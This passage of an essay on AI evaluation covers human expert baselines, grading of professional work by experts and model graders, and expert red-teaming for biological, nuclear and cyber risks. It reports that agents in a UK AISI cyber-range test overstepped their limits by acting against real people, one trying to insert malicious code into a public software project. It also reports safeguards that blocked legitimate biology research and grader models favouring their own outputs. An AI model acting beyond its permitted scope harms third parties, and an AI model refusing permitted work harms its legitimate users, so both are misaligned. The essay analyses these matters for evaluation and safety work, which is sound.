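The matched baseline is therefore harder to beat, and it is more informative for someone deciding whether to consult a model or a specialist. The unmatched baseline describes a single scientist handling every subject alone. A claim that a model "outperforms experts" could refer to either baseline.

Matching can also make the two scores cover different mixes of questions. If ten influenza specialists and only one poxvirus specialist take part, the baseline will mostly measure knowledge of influenza. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring the model on the questions each expert answered and counting how many experts it beats. An earlier study cited by Zhang and colleagues reported that a leading model outperformed 94% of virologists in their own areas of expertise on the Virology Capabilities Test, another SecureBio benchmark.

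### What benchmark reports leave out

Most published baselines are reported in much less detail. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 101 reports introducing benchmarks in which models answer questions about pictures. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people had taken part. One report stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues stress, but readers can't tell from the reports.

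They then tested how much the missing details matter. Participants answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks, seeing some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. Sometimes they read the question before seeing the picture, and sometimes only afterwards. Participants got 67% right when they saw the picture briefly and read the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. On one benchmark the gap was 24 percentage points. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 outscored people in the first condition and only 6 did in the second.

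One benchmark's published human score was 99%, but the highest human score Kang and colleagues could get was 61%. The comparison is approximate because they used a sample of the questions and a simpler answer format. Participants could not zoom in, so some picture details were probably too small to see. Even though these tasks needed only ordinary eyesight and no special training, the testing conditions determined whether people or models scored higher. Researchers measuring expert baselines must also deal with disagreement over who is qualified.

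The cost of experts' time is one reason to skip a baseline. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did not run a human baseline for *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI benchmark. Its public set includes 60 research problems, each designed to take a scientist at least three to five hours. Having three people attempt every problem would take at least 540 to 900 hours, and each problem would need people from the right speciality.

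When a baseline is missing, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain why and to give readers another way to interpret the score. For example, a panel of experts could agree in advance on the score that would worry them. Developers can also compare a model with its predecessors, but a series of small improvements might then look harmless even as the models become highly capable.

### When experts lose skill

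Human baselines can decline over time, because the people who take a test in 2030 may be less skilled than those who took one in 2020. Answer keys don't have this weakness, since a correct answer usually remains correct.

Suppose experts score 65% without AI and a model scores 60%. The experts then rely on AI for some years, and a new panel scores 58% on an equally difficult test. The model still scores 60%, but it has gone from five points below the experts to two points above them. In general,

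change in the model's lead = change in the model's score − change in the experts' score,

which here is 0 − (−7), or 7 points. These figures are invented, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a disputed study in which doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell by six points after AI became routine.

Evaluators can keep using the experts' original score of 65% until models score too high for the test to be useful. They then need a harder test and a new panel of experts to take it. If a model beats the new panel, readers can't tell from the result whether the model is stronger than earlier models or the experts are weaker than the original panel.

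Evaluators could check by giving the new panel some of the old questions as well, but a small panel would show only a large change. Suppose individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 12 people in each panel, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

15 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 6.1 points,

so a genuine fall of seven points would be hard to distinguish from luck. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 72 experts in each panel. ABC-Bench had 9 to 13 scored attempts per task.

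The effect of a lower baseline depends on how people use it. If a hospital accepts a diagnostic model because it matches doctors, a lower baseline can lead it to accept a worse model. In tests for dangerous abilities, evaluators may take a score below the experts' as a sign that a model poses little risk. Fewer models will score below a lower baseline, so evaluators who use it this way will err on the side of caution.

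### When people will not work without AI

Some people who could do a task without AI may refuse to. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had this problem when it studied how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. Like a human baseline for a benchmark, the study needed skilled people willing to work without AI.

In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR started a second experiment that August (METR, 2026). The 57 developers submitted tasks they intended to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI for half their work. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant completed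 none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

The results suggested that AI now saved time. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers returning from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI were missing. It considers the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

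METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI but accepts that the lower pay probably contributed, so the experiment doesn't show that developers would refuse however much they were paid. METR is considering shorter, more intensive sessions, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks. A benchmark's tasks are already fixed, so baseliners can't withhold the ones they don't want to do, though they can still decline to take part or give up halfway.

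Refusals could also hide a loss of skill. If half the people in a field still scored 70% without AI, and the other half had come to depend on it and scored 50%, the true average would be 60%. If half of the dependent group declined to take part, the average among the remaining people would be about 63%. Evaluators would then overestimate how much skill the field had kept.

### Should the experts have AI too?

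If almost everyone in a profession uses AI, comparing a model with people who work without AI can seem artificial. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that the field should focus more on how well people and AI perform together. They worry that the usual comparison between a model and a person encourages developers to build AI that replaces people. They would keep tests of models working alone, which they say measure something different.

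Some "human baselines" already include AI use, so they don't measure how well people do unaided. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a baseline from 420 people recruited online, who could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

Different questions call for different comparisons:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the model have the skill of a trained person? | Model alone and experts without AI |
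| Should experts use the model at work? | Experts with the model and experts with their present tools |
| Does an expert still improve on the model's work? | Experts with the model and the model alone |
| Does the model let untrained people do specialist work? | Novices with the model, novices without it, and experts without AI |

Studies that compare people, AI, and the two together can give different results. In *CentaurEval* (2025), software developers solved 20% of a set of coding tasks by themselves and 30% with AI, while AI alone solved none. Because the AI of the time could do almost none of these tasks alone, people had a lot to contribute. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of four biology tests, but that the models alone often did better still. The novices had evidently ignored some of the models' good answers or made them worse.

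Giving the experts AI would solve METR's recruitment problem, since nobody would have to give up their usual tools. But it makes a loss of unaided skill very hard to see. Return to the model with 60% accuracy and the experts whose own accuracy falls from 65% to 58%. Suppose they accept the model's answer on 80% of questions, chosen without regard to difficulty, and work out the rest themselves. Their combined score goes from

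0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 65 = 61%

to

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 58 = 59.6%.

A seven-point loss of skill shows up as a drop of 1.4 points, and a slightly better model would conceal even that.

A baseline from experts who use AI also goes out of date sooner than one from experts working without it. The baseline depends on which model the experts had and how skilled they were with it, so evaluators would have to measure it again whenever experts adopted a better model.

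## Grading open-ended professional work

Open-ended professional work has no answer key, so somebody has to read it and judge it. For example, two lawyers might each write a memo on whether a client should settle a dispute. One stresses that a key witness is weak and recommends settling, while the other stresses the cost of a trial and recommends a low first offer. Both memos may be sound, and so may two different care plans for the same patient. A program therefore can't grade a model's memo by comparing it with a single correct one written in advance.

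Experts can compare two pieces of work without knowing who produced them, or they can write a rubric. Alternatively, a model can grade the work, with or without a rubric.

### Comparing work blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI evaluation that relies on blind comparison and covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. For each task, the writer supplied a request based on their real work and the finished product they would hand over. Every task then went through at least three reviews, with an average of five. One reviewer, from the same occupation, checked that a colleague could complete the task with the information given.

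OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used them to compare models. A grader from the same occupation read the request and any reference files, ranked the unlabelled work of the model and the human professional, and explained the ranking in writing. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

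Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes

220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model.

A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The true figure could be higher, because graders averaged 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it. At that pace, the total would be about 3,600 hours, worth some $170,000 at median wages. The total would be lower if graders ranked several models' work in one sitting, as the procedure allowed.

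No single expert could do that year of grading, because a nurse cannot grade a film editor's work. Each occupation needs 45 comparisons per model, made by at least three people. GDPval therefore needs at least 132 graders across its 44 occupations, but each could finish their share for one model in two or three days. If one occupation ran short of graders, OpenAI would be unable to grade five tasks but could still grade the other 215.

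In the 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie slightly more than half the time, so the newer models were well ahead of the human professionals on these tasks.

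A win rate counts a slightly weaker slide deck and a dangerous mistake as equal losses. When a second group of experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better than the human's after all. GDPval also gives models complete instructions, which people at work often lack. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length and left it to work out the rest.

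### Refereeing AI proofs

Mathematicians agree far more than lawyers about what is correct, but a new proof can't be graded against an answer key either, because a theorem can have many valid proofs. A mathematician has to read the proof unless it is in a form that a computer can check.

*First Proof* (2026) set AI systems ten problems from its authors' own research. The authors had solved them but not published the solutions. They posted the problems online in February 2026 and gave everyone a week to try them, with no formal grading. Some of the AI solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

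The organisers planned the grading of the next round much more carefully. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that they accepted four systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that academic teams had built on publicly available models. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians would referee the solutions blind and rate each as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, the mathematician Gilbert adds that the graders would meet for two days. Other mathematicians would check the human solutions some weeks earlier, without exposure to language models.

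*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed, meaning it was graded as flawless or needing only minor revisions. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. These results are from June 2026, and models have since become much better at mathematics.

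Each problem cost only tens to hundreds of dollars in computing. If all four systems answered every problem, having two or three referees per proof would have required 80 to 120 reports. AI proofs can also be slow to read. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites mathematicians who complain that such proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. As models produce more proofs, refereeing could easily become the bottleneck, even if the number of mathematicians stays the same.

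### What a rubric can miss

With a rubric, experts do most of their work before the model is tested. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, used rubrics for its Legal Agent Benchmark. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. For each task, a model reads a case file and drafts documents such as a disclosure schedule or a summary of a deposition. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each task has 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria, with a median of 55.

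The main score counts only work that passes every criterion. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, independently of the others. It will meet them all only

0.97⁵⁵ = 0.19, or 19% of the time.

Artificial Analysis reported that in the first version of the test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every criterion on 14.2% of tasks. A model can score that low even if its work meets nearly all the criteria.

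A rubric can measure only what its author thought to include. In Harvey's own studies, lawyers choosing between two otherwise comprehensive answers often based their choice on hallucinations, or statements the model made up. A memo could satisfy all 55 criteria and still contain an invented fact that no criterion covered. The current version therefore has one model list suspected false statements and another re-examine them, and a single serious false statement reduces the task's score to zero. This check covers only the facts of the case, so a memo that misdescribes a precedent can still pass it.

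Supporters of rubrics argue that written criteria make experts' judgments more consistent. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple rules often made better predictions than clinicians' unstructured judgment. This research supports rubrics only indirectly, because researchers could check the predictions against what later happened to the patients, and a legal memo rarely has an outcome that would show which grader was right.

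Written criteria are also open to inspection, and I think this is the stronger argument for them.

Lawyers could see that Harvey's rubric had no check for invented facts, and Harvey and Artificial Analysis could add one. A grader who only picks the better of two memos doesn't show what to correct, so it helps to ask for written explanations, as GDPval does. Harvey collects thousands of these explanations from its blind comparisons and sorts them by the reason for the preference. Blind comparisons can reveal what a rubric has missed, and evaluators can then add it to the rubric and check every later answer for it.

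### How far a model grader agrees with experts

The current public ranking of models on GDPval's 220 tasks uses no expert graders. Artificial Analysis shows two models' work to a model grader, which picks the better work. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the ranking's first version used only Gemini 3 Pro for grading. Artificial Analysis now draws each grader from a panel of three models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

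Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* converts the results into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. A DeepSeek model is fixed at 1600 on this scale, and by the usual Elo formula Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with it. The ratings do not directly show how often a human professional would win.

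OpenAI tested its own GDPval grader, which it based on GPT-5, against the human experts. Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict H and an automated verdict A,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|,

averaged over all the comparisons. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

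Agreement is not accuracy. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently identifies the better one with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708,

which gives p = 0.82. The same reasoning puts the grader's accuracy at 0.74, so a gap of five points in agreement becomes a gap of eight in accuracy. Even a perfect grader would agree with an individual expert only 82% of the time. If the grader and the experts tend to make the same mistakes, for instance by favouring an attractive layout, the grader's accuracy is lower than 74%. And when two experts simply value different things in a memo, there may be no right answer for the grader to find.

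High agreement can also come from easy comparisons. If experts prefer the human's work to a weak model's nine times in ten, a program that always chooses the human's work will agree with them 90% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did find the highest agreement on work by the weakest models. The grader agreed with experts least when grading work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading GDPval.

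The First Proof referees' reports have been used to test automatic proof checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) left out one system whose proofs contained many errors, then kept only proofs that the referees unanimously rated flawless or unanimously sent back for major revisions. That left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. A checker that rejected everything would be right on 81% of them, so a useful test also has to report how many correct proofs a checker accepts.

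### Calibrating a grader to experts

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, published in October 2026 by Forum AI, a company that builds model graders, describes an attempt to bring graders closer to experts' judgments of AI answers about political news. Senior experts first judged examples and explained their reasoning, which the company turned into written standards. Two other experts then applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Forum AI adjusted its grader to match one set of these consensus labels and tested it on another.

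The grader classified each source cited in an answer as one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and decided whether a state controlled the outlet. It also judged whether each answer as a whole was politically neutral and, if not, which way it leaned. The table gives the results on the test set. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between the two experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. F1 measures how well the grader's labels matched the experts' consensus, combining the share of its labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels it found.

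| Judgment | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Grader against consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so an F1 of 0.86 beside an alpha of 0.72 does not mean that the grader was more reliable than the experts. Agreement on political lean fell just short of the minimum of 0.67 that Forum AI had set.

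Forum AI then asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build graders for source quality from a short description of the task. The agents had example answers but none of the experts' labels, and could revise their work once. The calibrated grader's chance-corrected agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79. Codex's grader scored 0.30, and Claude Code's scored 0.03, barely better than guessing.

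The agents had to guess what the experts meant by a bad source. Forum AI's experts counted commercial content as bad, for example, and distinguished state-controlled outlets from broadcasters such as the BBC, which receive public money but are editorially independent. A capable model could follow these rules if it were given them, but it could not be expected to come up with the same ones. The comparison therefore shows that the experts' standards and labels help, but not how much each contributes, because Forum AI did not test an ordinary model that had the written standards but no further calibration. Forum AI calls the comparison preliminary.

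Even the calibrated grader was much weaker at judging the overall quality of an answer's sources, where its ranking of answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking. The paper also acknowledges that expert consensus can be wrong and that a different panel might have set different standards. Each new field needs its own experts and standards.

### When experts have to come back

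A calibrated grader can score new models without experts present. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers 48,540 conversations, of which the experts reviewed only a sample. Reading all of them once, at five minutes each, would take about 4,000 hours.

Grading 20 models a year by hand on GDPval would take experts about 40,000 hours. Checking a model grader twice a year would take them 800 hours, if two experts each judged the same 200 comparisons per check at an hour per comparison. However, the margin of error on an agreement rate of 66% from 200 comparisons is between six and seven percentage points, so the check could easily miss a five-point decline in agreement. Experts also find it harder to agree about strong models' work, so evaluators may need more comparisons as models improve.

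A fixed timetable may be too slow if the models or the tasks change suddenly. Several signs suggest that a grader needs checking sooner:

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| The test includes new kinds of task or file | OpenAI's grader could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 GDPval tasks, including some that needed internet access |
| The models are stronger than the grader | Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians |
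| A new model is closely related to the grader | OpenAI's grader agreed least with experts on capable OpenAI models |
| Experts prefer work that scores lower | Lawyers objected to invented facts that Harvey's rubric did not cover |
| Similar tests give conflicting results | GPT-6 Astra improved on one test of office work and declined on another |
| Professional standards change | A new treatment guideline makes part of a care-plan rubric wrong |

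A warning sign does not prove that the grader is at fault. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than its predecessor on the GDPval tasks but about 90 points higher on AA-Briefcase, the company's test of long office projects. A 45-point gap means that the graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have done less thorough work. The graders may also have undervalued concise answers. A blind comparison by people in the relevant occupations could help test these explanations.

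When evaluators replace a grader, the new scores may not be comparable with earlier results. If they have kept the old models' work, they can have the new grader score it again, which takes computing time but no expert time. They still need experts to check that the new grader's scores are better than the old one's.

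## Testing for dangerous abilities with specialists

The main reason to use specialists for red-teaming is that a fluent answer to a dangerous question may not be useful. It may leave out the step where real projects fail, or get that step slightly wrong, and a reader without training in the field would not notice.

Specialists know which parts of a harmful project are hard. Much of the background is in textbooks, and a model that repeats it adds little. The hard parts are usually things like working out why an experiment failed when the experimenter seemed to do everything right. Someone who has dealt with such failures for years can question the model about them and tell whether its answers would work or only sound plausible.

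Specialists also have to judge *uplift*, which is how much a model improves a person's chances of success beyond what their existing tools allow. A correct answer provides no uplift if a search engine would have given it just as quickly.

Experts may overestimate uplift because they notice the model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions than a novice would. They may also underestimate it because the model tells them only things they already know, even though some of them would have taken a novice months to learn.

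### From a threat to a release decision

Evaluators first define the threat by describing who might cause harm, what resources they have and what currently stops them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model would have to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team to cross the higher one, according to *CB Threat Models*, part of an unofficial online summary of the company's documents. The lower threshold concerns help based on published knowledge.

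Evaluators need different experts for different threats. Someone who has trained students in a laboratory is well placed to judge whether a beginner could follow a model's advice. Judging whether a model can replace a leading scientist requires someone who can recognise a good new idea in the field, and far fewer people can do that.

The experts then probe the model and rate what they find. STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks by McCaslin and colleagues, includes questions that also apply to red-teaming. It asks developers to report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, how far the graders agreed, how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Such disagreement matters a great deal with a small panel. If two experts see no serious uplift and a third does,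 the third may be the only one who works on the relevant problem, and an average rating would hide the warning.

Publishing the details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive material out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The public then has to rely on the reviewing body having its own experts.

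A panel that finds nothing provides only limited reassurance. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that each expert has a 30% chance of discovering in the time available, independently of the others. The chance that *n* experts all miss it is

0.7ⁿ,

which is 34% for three experts and 3% for ten. Experts with similar training would tend to miss the same things, so the true risk could be higher.

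The last stage is the release decision, when developers can also choose to add protections or limit who can use a model. In what it called a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with added protections against help with weapons because its tests could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training. The company later released one model in two forms, according to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without some of them.

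These safeguards also restrict harmless uses. Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable for research or drug development. If experts overestimate a model's uplift, legitimate scientists lose a useful tool.

### How much the experts' view counted

Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview shows how expert opinion can outweigh high test scores. The system card covers expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests. On long virology tasks, the models scored between 0.79 and 1.00 out of 1, so the tests could show little further improvement. On average, Mythos Preview also did better than three-quarters of a group of top US specialists at predicting what biological sequences do, though it did not consistently match the top tenth. These figures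 come from *Section 2*, another page of the unofficial summary.

Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Most of the reasons listed in *CB Threat Models* are weaknesses that it takes a specialist to recognise. The model overcomplicated plans, struggled to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones, and did poorly on problems that needed new ideas. In a trial based on a catastrophic scenario, expert graders found no plan that was both credible and much improved by the model's help.

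The red team for chemical weapons had two experts in defence against them. Much like the biologists, they found the model a useful assistant that could not produce new insights. SecureBio's panel for GPT-5.5 was about as small, with three biologists.

Two or three specialists may be enough when a model plainly falls short, since any competent one would see it. Their judgment is less convincing when the model is close to the threshold. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic found it much less clear whether the model remained below the higher threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) again placed the model below the level needed to replace rare expert talent. Such a verdict depends heavily on who was asked, because few people can apply the standard of "rare expert talent".

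### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can recruit novices and measure how much a model helps them, rather than guess. An organiser of one such trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that in early 2025 models had begun to beat biologists on written tests, but that nobody knew whether this ability would help a beginner in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked without a teacher in the same Massachusetts laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions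 over eight weeks.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main measure was the share of people who completed all of the middle three, which together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate.

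The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

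AI helped novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on tasks they could do at a desk as novices without it. Part of the difference may come from manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it got them right no more often. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so they may have missed some of the available help.

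Experts did most of their work before and after the laboratory sessions. An advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security commented on the design, considered the risks of publishing and approved publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the board but no authority over the design. Scoring needed less judgment because instruments counted living cells, read DNA and measured the amount of virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

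Choosing the pass marks was harder. The researchers added an easier mark for the liquid-measuring task on the second day because few people were passing. They also lowered the mark for virus production after the trial, before they knew who had been in which group, because of limits in the materials they had supplied. Seeing that a target is unreasonable takes experience, unlike reading a number off an instrument.

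The trial also casts some doubt on how well specialists know which steps are hard for other people. In a survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The trial's planners had expected even higher rates. Assembling DNA and producing virus were harder than expected, while growing cells was easier, even though experts usually learn it from a mentor. An expert who had only questioned the models could have made the same mistakes, with no trial results to correct them.

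Trials are slow, however. The participants attended an average of 37 sessions each and together spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. The experiment ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with AI now.

### Nuclear weapons and security clearances

A biologist can check much of a model's advice against published research, but many of the most important details of nuclear weapons design are secret. Only people with a security clearance can say whether a model has got them right. An AI company cannot simply hire these experts, and they may not be free to tell the company which answers were correct, because confirming a good guess could reveal a secret.

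Anthropic's solution was to work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. From 2024, the agency's specialists tested Claude in a secure setting. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had developed a *classifier*, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

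The government's experts supplied a list of signs that distinguish an interest in weapons from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it so that Anthropic's engineers could use it without seeing the secrets behind it. Anthropic then created test conversations and compared the classifier's outputs with the labels the experts would expect.

A program can apply the list to millions of conversations without further help from the people who wrote it. But outsiders can't check whether it covers the right things, and only a very small group can revise it.

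Some human review is also likely to remain. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is worrying, and the classifier catches 96% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 960 worrying ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Ordinary staff could dismiss most of the false alarms, such as a student's physics homework, but they might need the NNSA's help with a question that resembles weapons work.

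### Attacks on simulated networks

Cybersecurity tests depend less on opinion because a program can check whether an attack worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses *cyber ranges*, which it describes as simulated networks built by experts. A model starts with limited access and tries to reach a protected part of the network.

AISI first adapted public hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and barely represented the monitoring that defenders do. One of AISI's own cyber ranges, The Last Ones, required 32 steps to take over a small company's simulated network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

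AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports on the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and nobody told them how. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

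| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply with 95% confidence that the true success rate on this range is at least 78%. No panel of experts had to agree on what counted as success.

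Experts still have to judge how far the result applies elsewhere. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range also lacked some recent security updates and the cloud services that most organisations use. AISI nevertheless said that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities. OpenAI had released both models with safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

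### Who builds the range and finds its faults

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain challenging for much longer. AISI's specialists will now need to build a harder test to measure the next improvement.

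Some of that work can serve several evaluators. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, for example, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. However, any fault in a shared range can affect every evaluation that uses it.

Zero Energy had at least one fault. Zorz reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a better starting position than AISI had intended. They still had to defeat the hardened systems inside, so the error weakens the result but doesn't fully account for it. A program that checked only whether the model had reached its goal would have recorded an ordinary success. Finding the error takes someone who knows how the network should behave and examines how the model got through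 it.

Faults can also make a range too hard, and these are easier to overlook. If the builders planted and tested a weak path, they know that a solution exists. Zero Energy had no such path, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would not have shown whether the model was too weak or the task was impossible. The later successes showed that the task was possible, at least for the network as AISI had configured it.

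An earlier AISI test went wrong more seriously. In July 2026, the institute ran seven models 122 times on two ranges with open internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, and one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* says that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. The faulty instructions were only part of the explanation, since some agents with correct instructions did the same.

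General security monitoring, not the range's own scoring, revealed the problem by detecting unusual data leaving the system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and later combined automated scans of all the runs with expert analysis. Meanwhile, the software project's human maintainer had rejected the malicious code. AISI has since added checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works, and monitoring designed to stop out-of-scope actions as they happen.

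A claim that a model can carry out "hard" cyberattacks relies on human judgment of what is hard, even though the success of each attack is a matter of fact. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware, with challenges graded from Easy to Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. Astra's better score on Hard than on Medium may be chance, or the tasks that are hard for specialists may not be the ones that are hard for models.

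## Is the supply of experts shrinking?

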